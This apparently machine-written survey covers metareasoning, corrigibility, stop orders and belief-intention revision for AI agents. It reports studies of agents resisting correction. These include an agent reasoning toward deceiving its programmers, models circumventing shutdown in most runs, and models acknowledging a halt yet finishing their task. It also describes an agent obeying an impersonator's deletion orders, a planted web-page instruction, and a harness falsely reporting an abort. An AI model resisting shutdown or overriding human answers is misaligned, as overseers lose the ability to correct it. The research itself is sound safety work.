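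Working out the best sequence of computations is usually much harder than this, because the value of one thought can depend on what the agent thinks next. Russell and Wefald therefore had the agent look only one computation ahead and treat each as if it were the last before acting. This can go wrong if, for example, the agent could establish the fault by reading both the database's date settings and the billing software's manual, but neither document alone would change its mind. The agent would then give each document a value of zero and read neither. Researchers are still working on the difference between a computation's immediate value and the value of the later ones it makes possible, according to *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026).

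Short-sighted estimates can still be useful. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) says that finding the optimal sequence of computations is intractable, but reports that short-sighted methods have outperformed agents that don't reason about their computations.

### The regress objection

Deciding whether to think takes thought, and deciding whether to make that decision would take more. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that the resources an agent spends reasoning about its reasoning are no longer available for carrying out the solution.

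Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. They could pick an amount, or choose a method for picking the amount, or choose a way of choosing the method, and so on. Each step up seems to improve the description of their problem in the same way as the last.

Some theorists have tried to solve all the levels at once by proving that the series of problems eventually settles to a limit. Thorstad objects that a person or machine with limited resources doesn't face anything like this limit, which typically comes after uncountably many levels. In one such model, a solution exists only if the agent does the same thing whatever the evidence. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that the agent stop at some level and do something good enough. Thorstad replies that "good enough" needs a standard, and that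 the agent could deliberate about that standard too.

Thorstad treats each level of deliberation as a separate problem with its own best solution. At the higher levels, the best solution is often to do nothing, because each further level of thinking about thinking takes more effort and improves the final choice less. An agent can therefore act without resolving every level first.

A rough estimate of $p$ often seems to be enough to decide whether to defer. If the threshold is 75% and the agent puts $p$ between 20% and 60%, it can finish the batch without calculating $p$ exactly. A designer can calculate thresholds before the task begins, or the agent can learn a stopping rule from experience. Either way, applying the rule takes a simple comparison and no further deliberation, so the regress stops there.

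Bratman would excuse an agent that carries on out of a reasonable habit. Thorstad judges the habit separately from the action it produces, so the habit can be rational even when the action is not. Someone reviewing the agent's log can therefore count a batch of bad records as a mistake without concluding that the rule needs changing. The rule needs changing only if another would do better over many cases, after accounting for the time and computation needed to apply it.

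### Where the numbers come from

The inequality is easy to apply once the agent has $p$, $L$ and $C$, but the theory doesn't supply them. A small change in what the agent assumes about the sender can change the decision. Suppose 5% of databases like this one have a date fault, and the sender reports 80% of those faults. If the sender also reports a fault in 2% of the databases without one, a report is 68% likely to be true. If that false-alarm rate is 10%, the probability falls to 30%. With the 2-minute perfect check and no deletion ahead, the agent should check the report at 68% and finish the batch at 30%. An agent that has just encountered a sender has little basis for choosing between the two false-alarm rates.

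The agent might estimate $L$ and $C$ from records of past repairs, but those records won't include new kinds of damage. In the example, the irreversible step dominates the result because of a single guess, the 200 minutes. Adding up minutes also assumes that an hour of trouble matters equally no matter who has it, yet the person who sorts out a partly loaded batch may not be the person whose customers get the wrong bills. Schut and Wooldridge's method for reconsidering plans needs even more information, because the agent has to know how its environment tends to change and those tendencies have to stay the same throughout. They acknowledge that this is a lot to assume.

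All of these figures also depend on the agent's goal. A wrong date is a loss because the company wants usable records. If the message is that the company has cancelled the new database, each further record is progress under the old goal but wasted effort under the new one, and the inequality gives no way to choose between the two goals.

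## Why new goals and stop orders need their own rules

Good's theorem also assumes a fixed goal, since the utilities $u_{ij}$ are the same on both sides of its inequality. Under that assumption, new information can change which option the agent expects to be best, but not how it values each outcome.

A new final goal changes the standard by which an agent judges its choices. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. If the record-moving agent's final goal is to fill the new database, and the company tells it to want an empty database instead while 400 records remain to be moved, the agent will judge the switch by its old goal. By that goal, switching loses 400 records and gains nothing. Learning more about the company's reasons won't help, because the agent would judge those by the old goal too.

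*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that maximizes a utility function $U$ and learns that its programmers meant it to maximize $U^*$. The agent can believe this completely, but switching to $U^*$ scores badly by $U$, so the belief gives the agent a reason to prevent the switch, perhaps by deceiving the programmers.

Most instructions that arrive mid-task are less drastic. Three cases need separate treatment:

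- **A clarified request.** The user explains that "all customers" meant only the active ones. The agent still aims to do what the user wants, and now knows more about what that is.
- **A replaced final goal.** Somebody changes what the agent ultimately pursues, and nothing in the old goal recommends the new one.
- **An order to stop.** The sender wants the agent to cease and may give neither a reason nor another goal.

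The same message can fall under different cases for different agents. "We've cancelled the new database" clarifies the task for an agent that aims to do what the company wants, but an agent whose final goal is to fill the database would have to give up that goal to accept the message.

### Treating instructions as evidence

A designer can therefore remove the asymmetry for requests by giving the agent the single fixed aim of getting the user what they want, and leaving it unsure what that is. Whatever the user says is then evidence about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch; propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The action is worth $U$ to the human,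 and switching off is worth 0.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant could book a traveler into an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking's value to the traveler is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, the traveler will say yes whenever the value is positive. That happens 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

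Even a confident assistant should ask. If it puts the value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. In general, the advantage of asking over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \min\{P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\}$$

The first term is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the loss it would risk by acting without permission. In the first hotel example they are 18 and 8, so asking gains 8. Neither term can be negative, so asking never does worse on average, just as free information never does under Good's theorem.

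The result holds only if the human chooses according to $U$. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch whether the action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing by waiting, and it would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

### When the agent is wrong about the user

People sometimes give misleading answers, and agents sometimes mishear them. If the traveler's answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$ to the confident assistant. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%, that assistant does better by booking without asking. The less confident assistant does better by asking unless $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 31%. Uncertainty about the user's wishes makes an agent more willing to defer but doesn't guarantee that it will.

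Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. An assistant that defers has to obey the answer, while one that only learns it can still do as it likes. Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to read a stop order, but no general reason to obey it. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong. After hearing "no", the confident assistant still thinks there is a 16% chance that the traveler would like the hotel. Booking gains 45 on average if the traveler likes it and loses only 5 on average if not, so the assistant books anyway.

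Neth argues that letting an agent overrule people is only as safe as the agent's starting beliefs about them. This applies even when the person is probably mistaken and overruling them seems right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own example of a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. The design was attractive because nobody would have to write down exactly what people want, but now somebody has to get the agent's starting beliefs right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a similar objection from Carey, that an agent with wrong beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

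A person who reasons perfectly can still make a bad decision if they lack information. For example, a traveler who hasn't heard that the cheaper hotel has closed might refuse a booking they would have wanted. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the agent each see only part of the situation, the agent can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is fully rational.

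The fixed aim may also be wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off by programmers who wanted to stop it from drugging people. Treating instructions as evidence works well when someone clarifies a request, but it can't correct an agent that is wrong about what the instructions are evidence of.

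### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It must at least tolerate their attempts to change it or turn it off, without manipulating or deceiving them. It should also repair broken safety measures or report them, and any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

They tried to write a utility function that would make an agent respect a shutdown button and otherwise pursue its normal goal. If the agent values being shut down too little, it will pay to stop people from pressing the button. If it values shutdown too highly, it will pay to get them to press it, perhaps by behaving badly. The natural repair is to make the two outcomes equally attractive. The agent maximizes its normal utility $U_N$ until somebody presses the button, and $U_S + f$ afterwards, where $U_S$ rewards shutting down and

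$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

This agent shuts down on command and won't sacrifice any normal utility to make a press of its shutdown button more or less likely. But it also won't sacrifice any to keep the button useful. For example, if it writes software to control heavy building machinery, it won't spend any time making the machines respond to a shutdown command.

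It also plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and 0 for tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Since the agent assumes no press, it values this plan at 10. Thornley (2024) later proved in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

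*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the agent's single score with five: one each for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no task reward can justify acting without waiting. In a one-step version of the off-switch game, the best policy is then always to wait, even if the human often chooses badly. This avoids Neth's threshold because waiting no longer depends on how much the agent trusts the human's answer.

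A corrigible agent also obeys bad answers. Nayebi proves that such an agent can do more harm than good, and the guarantee of net benefit assumes an overseer who says no whenever acting would be worse than not acting. When the agent learns its scores from data and acts over many steps, Nayebi's guarantee limits the probability of a violation but doesn't reduce it to zero. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers another method and claims it can make an agent with any goal accept updates.

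Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but when he asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it and does. He argues that Thornley's theorem about preventing shutdown describes agents that nobody has asked to stop. He also argues that a request to stop should make an agent think that continuing is more dangerous than it had supposed. Neth's objection applies to this second argument because it depends on the agent trusting the person who asks. The first argument doesn't depend on that trust, but designers still have to produce an agent whose preferences change on request, as the dog's do.

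Thorstad also warns that fixes can make agents less useful. One training method makes agents indifferent to how long they run. In his example, an agent can collect one coin in two moves, or press a button to get three extra moves and collect two coins. The trained agent chooses between the short and long runs at random, and would do so no matter how many coins the long run offered.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved math problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to keep answering in 88–95% of runs. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading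 models by explaining that, to comply, they should request the next problem. People who give an agent a stop order should therefore explain what it has to do to comply.

### Halting at once or at a safe point

An immediate halt can be dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent running heavy machinery should let go of the controls the moment it receives a shutdown signal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) collects cases from industries that have faced this question for longer. Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the very leak the operators wanted to prevent. In 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, shut down a burning locomotive that was supplying air to a parked oil train's brakes. The brakes lost pressure and the train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where it exploded and burned, killing 47 people.

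Regulators often allow for an orderly stop. When the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", though Perez complains that such rules rarely define what a safe state is.

But an agent that may choose its own stopping point can put it off forever. If it counts the value of every record it hasn't yet moved as part of $C$, the cost of stopping in the earlier inequality, $C$ will seem too high to justify stopping until the job is done. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a rule against this. On receiving a halt, the agent may take only the smallest step needed to leave things safe, even if the task is unfinished, and must then report what it has done.

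Munirathinam tested whether models obey such a halt during a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. In the 20 runs where the halt arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time and still finished the check. Stopping partway was safe, since the commands only read information. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. These are old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A program outside the model, built to end the run when the halt arrived, did so in all 120 trials across six models.

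A compromise is to let the agent wind down for a short period that someone other than the agent sets and the harness enforces. As before, each bad record takes 2 minutes to repair and a half-loaded batch takes 15. Suppose the harness allows at most seven more records after a stop order. The table gives the repair time each rule could add if the dates are wrong.

| Rule | 5 records left in the batch | 10 records left in the batch |
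|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Continue only if seven records will finish the batch | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Continue for up to seven records regardless | 10 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Let the agent decide when to stop | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The third rule can be worse than halting at once, because the agent may use up its allowance and still leave a half-loaded batch. The limit should also rule out irreversible operations, such as deleting old copies. If the sender suspects the agent itself is faulty, the period should be zero wherever an abrupt halt is safe, and other software or a person should do any winding down.

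*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, is stricter than Munirathinam's rule. After an interruption, an agent may observe, pause, cancel pending operations, save its place and report. Any further work that changes the outside world counts as unsafe, so even finishing the current batch would be a failure. This is a good rule where the harness can undo a partial batch, but a poor one where stopping partway is dangerous, as when a crane is holding a load.

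During any delay, the agent should confirm that it has received the stop order. On the London Underground, pulling a passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little response and climbed out onto the track.

The confirmation also has to be true. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes interrupting a 30-second command in its own harness. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found similar failures in several independently designed agent frameworks, where a cancelled or paused run could sometimes still make changes that people assumed it couldn't.

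### Checking who gave the order

Suppose the record-moving agent opens a web page to look up the new database's date format and finds an instruction for agents to abandon their work and delete their copies. The agent can check the date format by opening a few records, but nothing in the database could show that it should adopt the goal of deleting its copies. It has to establish that the instruction came from somebody entitled to give it before adopting that goal. Until then, the agent should treat the instruction only as information about what the page contains. The same applies to instructions in a document or an email, however official they sound.

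*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. Perez describes a submissive agent. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to delete its files, hand over its administrative privileges and shut itself down. Nayebi ranks obedience above every other aim, which makes it more important to verify who gave an order, because a forged order would also override everything else.

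The agent therefore needs to know which channel an order came through. Half of Munirathinam's halts to the two OpenAI models arrived in the output of the agent's own commands, and the models acknowledged none of them. Ignoring orders in such output makes an agent harder to mislead with planted ones, but it can also make the agent miss a real halt. A separate channel that only authorized people can write to, and that the harness marks as theirs, would let the agent ignore orders planted in a web page without missing a real stop order.

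Authorized people can also disagree. In another of Munirathinam's tests, a server displayed a notice barring automated agents, but according to the agent's instructions, the owner had approved the work. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all five. Designers should settle in advance who has authority over which decisions, including the decision to resume after a stop.

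The more harm a false stop order could do, the more thoroughly an agent should check it before obeying. Anyone may press an escalator's emergency stop button, because stopping it is usually safe, but US rules leave the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to qualified operators. Controls that are open to everyone do get misused. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in a year, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Where pausing does little harm, an agent can pause first and check the sender afterwards. The agent that obeyed the stranger could safely have paused for him, but it should have confirmed who he was before deleting files or giving up control.

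## Logics for revising beliefs and plans together

An agent that has accepted a report or an order must still work out which of its other beliefs and plans it can keep. Logicians first studied how to revise beliefs alone and added plans later.

### Accepting a new belief

The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published *On the logic of theory change* in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, and describes how $K$ should change when the agent accepts a new sentence, $p$.

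Suppose the record-moving agent believes three things:

- The 600 records have arrived in the new database.
- If the 600 records have arrived, the billing software can read them.
- The old database still has its copies.

It then accepts a report that the billing software can't read the 600 records. To stay consistent, it must stop believing either that the records have arrived or that arriving makes them readable. Logic alone doesn't determine which. The agent therefore looks for the largest parts of its beliefs that don't conflict with the report. One part keeps the arrival of the records and the old copies, and the other keeps the rule about readability and the old copies. If the agent has a log of every write but took the rule from a manual, it should keep the arrival and drop the rule. If it has no preference, it keeps only what both parts contain, which is the belief about the old copies.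 Then it adds the report. In symbols,

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

where $\div$ removes a sentence and $+$ adds one. The original theory applies this to everything that follows logically from the agent's beliefs, and a short list like the one above is a later simplification known as a belief base.

Revision in AGM satisfies six basic rules, or postulates. Four of them do most of the work:

- Success: the agent believes $p$ afterwards.
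- Consistency: its new beliefs don't contradict one another, unless $p$ contradicts itself.
- Inclusion: it believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs together with $p$.
- Vacuity: if $p$ doesn't conflict with its old beliefs, it gives none of them up.

The other two require the agent to believe whatever follows from its beliefs, and to treat two wordings of the same claim alike.

These postulates protect old beliefs less than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent can satisfy all six even if it forgets everything except the new report whenever a report conflicts with its beliefs. The record-moving agent could hear about the dates and forget that the old database has copies. Some logicians have added conditions that protect unrelated beliefs.

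The important postulate for deferral is success, which requires the agent to believe $p$ once it arrives as an input. The formula cannot represent a sentence that the agent has received but not yet accepted. If the agent is going to check the sender or finish the batch first, it has to decide that before it applies the theory.

### Learning about the world, or learning that it changed

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the AGM postulates suit "revision", in which an agent learns more about an unchanged world, but not "update", in which it changes its beliefs because the world has changed.

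The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a table that starts with either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If you learn that the table holds a book, you should conclude that there is no magazine. If you learn instead that somebody has just put a book on it, you shouldn't conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

For the record-moving agent, the distinction affects how much of its finished work is in doubt. All 600 records are bad if the new database has always stored dates in the unreadable format, but most may be fine if an administrator changed the format a minute ago.

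One solution is to attach a time to every sentence, so that the agent believes "the format was unreadable at 5:10" and not just "the format is unreadable". This is especially useful for an agent that defers. If it puts a message aside without recording the time the message refers to, it may treat an old description as current when it returns to the message at the end of the batch.

### Why rejecting a report is not deferring it

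Several later theories drop the success postulate. In screened revision, the agent rejects any report that contradicts its core beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, it accepts only sentences from a set it considers credible. In selective revision, it may accept part of a report, for example that some of the dates are unreadable but not that all of them are.

When an agent rejects a report under one of these theories, its beliefs are the same as if it had never received the report. To defer the decision instead, the agent needs to store the report with a time or event that will prompt it to reconsider.

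A simple way to add this would be a waiting list of pairs $(p, e)$, where $e$ is the time or event at which the agent returns to $p$. $K$ stays the same until $e$ occurs, when the agent replaces $K$ with $K * p$ and removes the pair from the list.

An agent with such a list can sometimes avoid unnecessary work. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed postulates for repeated revision. Under one of them, accepting $p$ and then a sentence that contradicts $p$ leaves the same beliefs as accepting only the later sentence. If one message says the dates are unreadable and the next says they were readable all along, an agent that reads both at the end of the batch can skip the first. If it had acted on the first message immediately, it might already have converted 600 correct records.

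"Improvement" is the established operation closest to deferral. It makes a sentence more plausible to the agent without yet making it a belief, so a second report might then be enough to convince the agent. Improvement lets the agent remember unconfirmed reports, but it doesn't set a deadline for checking them.

### Three strategies for keeping an intention

Logics of intention represent time. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff reject two opposite policies, as Bratman and colleagues do. One is to choose again after every change, as classical decision theory requires. The other is to run to the end without reassessing anything, as an ordinary computer program does.

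Between these extremes, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three strategies that differ in what makes an agent drop an intention. The table applies each strategy to an agent that intends to fill the new database.

| Strategy | Keeps the intention until | If the new database is beyond repair | If the agent gives up the goal because the company cancels the move |
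|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Carries on | Carries on |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or stops believing that success is possible | Stops | Carries on |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops when the database is beyond repair because, in this logic, an agent can't have a goal that it believes is impossible to achieve.

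None of these strategies makes the agent stop for the date fault, since it can still fill the database and the company still wants it to. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. That agent would stop if the company cancelled the move, but it would keep loading unconverted records for as long as it could. It therefore handles the date fault poorly, because only the method needs to change.

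Rao and Georgeff also add an axiom against "infinite deferral", which requires that every intention end at some point. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded, so under this axiom it must eventually believe it has succeeded. That belief may be false, and the proof doesn't depend on the agent doing anything. They acknowledge that such theorems are less useful than one would like. The axiom also doesn't set a deadline, so an agent could delay acting for any finite time and still satisfy it.

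### Shoham's two databases

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), by van Zee, Doder and colleagues, opens with a story about a household robot named Bobby, whose problems are mostly about timing. Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when somebody tells it to clean, and abandons the cleaning when a friend asks it to clear snow off a car. The manufacturer updates it to drop tasks less easily, but Bobby then leaves everything until the last moment and reaches the grocery store just after closing time. A third version schedules its tasks but can't reschedule them, so when it starts three hours of cleaning at noon, it misses the shopping it had planned for two.

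In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), Yoav Shoham proposed organizing such an agent around two stores, one for beliefs and one for intentions, that a planner writes to. Each intention is a pair $(a, t)$, meaning that the agent will take action $a$ at time $t$. Each store must be consistent internally and with the other. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge explain in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* that the two are linked because intentions depend on beliefs about the future and about what the agent can do.

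Shoham's rules treat the conditions for an action differently from its results. An agent that intends to take the train to Paris should plan on being in Paris afterwards. It doesn't have to believe that there are tickets left, but it must not believe that they have sold out. This lets the agent plan before it has settled every detail, but the plan rests on assumptions and has to change if the agent learns that one of them is false.

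Planning on success creates a problem that McDermott described in 1982. In his example, Dudley sees Nell tied to a railway track and plans to rescue her. He expects the plan to work, so he believes she will be safe. But then he has no reason to rescue her, so he drops the plan, and she is in danger again.

To avoid this, van Zee and colleagues separate two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs hold whatever the agent decides to do, including beliefs about which actions are possible. Weak beliefs are what follows if the agent also carries out its intentions:

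$$WB = Cn(SB \cup \{do(a)_t : (a,t) \in I\})$$

Here $SB$ is the set of strong beliefs, $I$ is the set of intentions, and $Cn$ adds everything that follows logically. Dudley's weak beliefs rule out a future in which the train hits Nell, but his strong beliefs allow for one. He keeps the plan because his planner uses the strong beliefs to decide whether she needs rescuing.

### Coherence

An agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent if its strong beliefs leave open at least one future in which it can carry out everything it intends. Icard, Pacuit and Shoham (2010) made the first attempt to define this condition. *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions* (van Zee, Dastani and colleagues, 2015) showed that their definition was too weak, because it required a possible future in which the conditions for every intended action were met, but not one in which the agent took those actions.

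*AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016), by van Zee and Doder, gives an example of a plan that the old definition of coherence wrongly accepts. A researcher can afford either a workshop or the conference that follows it, but not both. In a future where they stay home during the workshop, they can afford each trip when it starts. This meets the conditions for both trips, so the old definition counts a plan to attend both as coherent. The corrected definition checks whether the agent can take the actions in sequence, with each one using up money or time before the next.

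Even the corrected definition can count too many plans as coherent. Bobby intends to buy food and, two steps later, cleaning equipment, but it has money for only one of them. Its plan is still coherent if it considers it possible to rob a bank in between. Bobby may then be committed to the robbery without having intended it, because no other future lets it buy both. Van Zee and colleagues recommend ruling out such an action in the strong beliefs or removing it from the list of available actions, but both remedies require the designer to anticipate the action.

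### When a new fact forces an intention out

Van Zee and colleagues revise the two stores in a fixed order. The agent first revises its strong beliefs by the AGM postulates, without consulting its intentions, so that wanting something to be true never counts as evidence for it. Then it repairs its intentions under five further rules:

1. The result must be coherent.
2. A new intention goes in if the agent could carry it out on its own, even if every old intention has to go.
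3. If the new intention fits with all the old ones, the agent keeps them all.
4. The agent adds no other intentions.
5. It drops no more intentions than it has to.

Their representation theorem describes every method that follows these rules. Each such method amounts to a ranking of the possible situations by plausibility, together with a selection function that picks which intentions to keep. When the agent learns $\varphi$ and may also adopt a new intention $i$,

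$$Mod(\psi') = \min(Mod(\varphi), \leq_\psi) \qquad I' = \gamma_I(Mod(\psi'), i)$$

The left-hand formula means that the agent's new beliefs, $\psi'$, describe the most plausible situations in which $\varphi$ is true. On the right, the selection function $\gamma_I$ uses those beliefs to choose the new intentions, $I'$. The converse also holds, so any suitable ranking and selection function produces a method that obeys the rules. A designer who accepts the rules therefore has to supply both, and the theorem gives no basis for preferring one suitable choice over another.

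In their worked example, Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 1. It ranks four possibilities, with lower numbers more plausible:

| What Bobby can afford | Rank before | Rank after learning that it can't buy both |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Either one, but not both | 1 | 0 |
| Only the cheaper one | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 |

Bobby initially believes it can afford both the food and the equipment. When it learns that it can't, the most plausible remaining possibility is that it can afford either one alone. Its two intentions are no longer coherent, so it must drop one. Van Zee and colleagues use a selection function that keeps the earliest intentions, so Bobby still intends to buy the food but no longer intends to buy the equipment. A function that kept the equipment instead would satisfy the rules equally well.

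Suppose the fact was wrong, and Bobby learns before it goes shopping that it can afford both after all. It regains the belief but not the intention to buy equipment, because rule 4 prevents the store from adding an intention that nobody has submitted. The planner would have to generate it again. This gives an agent some reason to confirm a doubtful fact before dropping an intention, or at least to record what it dropped and why.

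Another of their examples shows that waiting can save part of a plan. An agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it can't eat after seeing the dentist, and it also forms a new intention to see a movie at mealtime. If it handles both changes together, it drops the meal and keeps the dentist and the movie. If it handles the fact first, it may drop the dentist to save the meal, then drop the meal for the movie, and end up with only the movie. An agent that expects related news soon may therefore do better to wait and revise once.

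The rules give an agent no goals and no way to decide whether to accept an instruction, and it needs both to handle interruptions well. Rule 2 puts the latest instruction ahead of everything it conflicts with, as the first Bobby did. Van Zee and colleagues assume that something outside the logic has already decided whether to accept the instruction. An agent can drop the cleaning equipment, but without goals it has no reason to look for a cheaper brand.

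### Which finished work survives a change of mind

When a user changes a request partway through, a language-model agent often has results as well as intentions. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, asks which of these the agent should reuse. It can keep a result, patch it with little effort, or discard it and redo the work.

In the main example, an agent looking for a hotel has run a search, filtered the results by location, and then filtered them by rating. It still has to rank what is left. The user might then send one of three messages:

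- "Also check the reviews." All three results are still good, and the agent adds a step.
- "Never mind the fancy options." The agent drops the rating filter and patches the ranking step to cover the longer list.
- "I'd rather be near the airport." The agent keeps the search but discards the location filter's result. It also discards the rating filter's result, because that filter worked on a list of hotels in the wrong place.

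The last message is the difficult one. The user didn't mention ratings, so an agent that considers the rating filter in isolation will probably keep a useless result.

Chowdhury adapts the AGM postulates to this problem. Success means that the finished plan meets the new request, and inclusion means that the agent reuses only results that are still valid. Chowdhury adds a further postulate, minimality, which means that the agent finishes with as little work as possible. The main theorem is that no fixed rule can guarantee both inclusion and minimality if it judges each step only by the requirement behind it and whether the user changed that requirement.

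The proof needs just two cases. In both, the user changes the location after the agent has sorted a list of hotels by guest rating.

- In one case, an earlier step made the list by removing hotels with fewer than three stars, and the agent hasn't filtered by location yet. The sorted list is still valid, so the cheapest choice is to keep it.
- In the other case, an earlier step made the list by removing hotels far from the old location. The sorted list is now useless.

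The rule's input about the sorting step is the same in both cases, since the step depends on ratings and the user hasn't changed the rating requirement, so its answer must be the same too. Keeping the list reuses a bad result in the second case, while patching or discarding it wastes work in the first. Choosing at random wouldn't help, since a rule that keeps the list with probability $q$ is unsafe with probability $q$ in the second case and wasteful with probability $1-q$ in the first.

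Chowdhury's remedy is to track how the steps depend on one another. A model classifies the user's message once to identify which requirement changed. An ordinary program then follows a record of dependencies and marks everything that depends on that requirement, directly or indirectly. The method satisfies all the postulates if the classification is right, the record is complete, and an exact planner fills the gaps.

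### Tests of judging once

Chowdhury tested this on 1,080 cases from CostBench, a travel-planning benchmark in which each tool call has a cost. The cases came from 120 requests, each changed in different ways at an early, middle or late point. In the table, 0% of possible savings means the agent did no better than starting again, and 100% means it reused everything it safely could.

| Method | Correct answers | Share of possible savings |
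|---|---|---|
| Start again | 100% | 0% |
| Carry on with the old request | 0% | – |
| Keep every result | 67% | – |
| Follow the dependencies with a fixed program | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o judges each step | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o classifies the change once | 100% | 90% |

The fixed program finished at an average cost of 67.95, 43% less than the 119.15 for starting again. When GPT-4o judged each step, it never reused a bad result, but it discarded many good ones.

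The 90% comes from a different sample than the 44%, one of 300 cases in which Chowdhury reworded the messages to make them harder to classify. GPT-4o classified all 60 of the simpler, templated messages correctly and recovered all the savings. Its mistakes on the reworded messages all came from reading "that's more than I need" as a change of preference. They led it to redo work unnecessarily, which is the safer kind of mistake.

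Judging each step separately is less wasteful on some tasks. On 150 cases built from STT-Arena, where the goal is a checklist, GPT-4o recovered 98.5% of the savings with this method and gave one wrong answer. Checklist items probably depend on one another less than search steps do, so judging them separately loses less information.

Chowdhury also built 188 artificial cases to test the theorem more directly. In a third of them, at least one step became invalid only because of a change further upstream. The table gives the share of possible savings and, in brackets, the number of bad results reused.

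| Model | Judges each step | Judges each step, knowing whether its inputs survived | Classifies the change once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

The models in the middle column had all the information they needed and still used it poorly, so the theorem explains only part of the failure. The perfect scores in the right column are due in large part to the setup, which gave the program a correct record of every dependency.

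A separate experiment used GPT-5 with real tool calls on 120 STT-Arena tasks. When the agent kept its work so far and the full message history, it passed 11% of the tasks, no more than when it started over. When it kept the work but replaced the history with a summary of what was done and what remained, it passed 52%. The old messages may have pulled the agent back toward the old request, or the summary may have made the remaining work clearer. The experiment doesn't show which, but an agent that accepts a new goal should probably get a fresh statement of it rather than just another message at the end of a long history.

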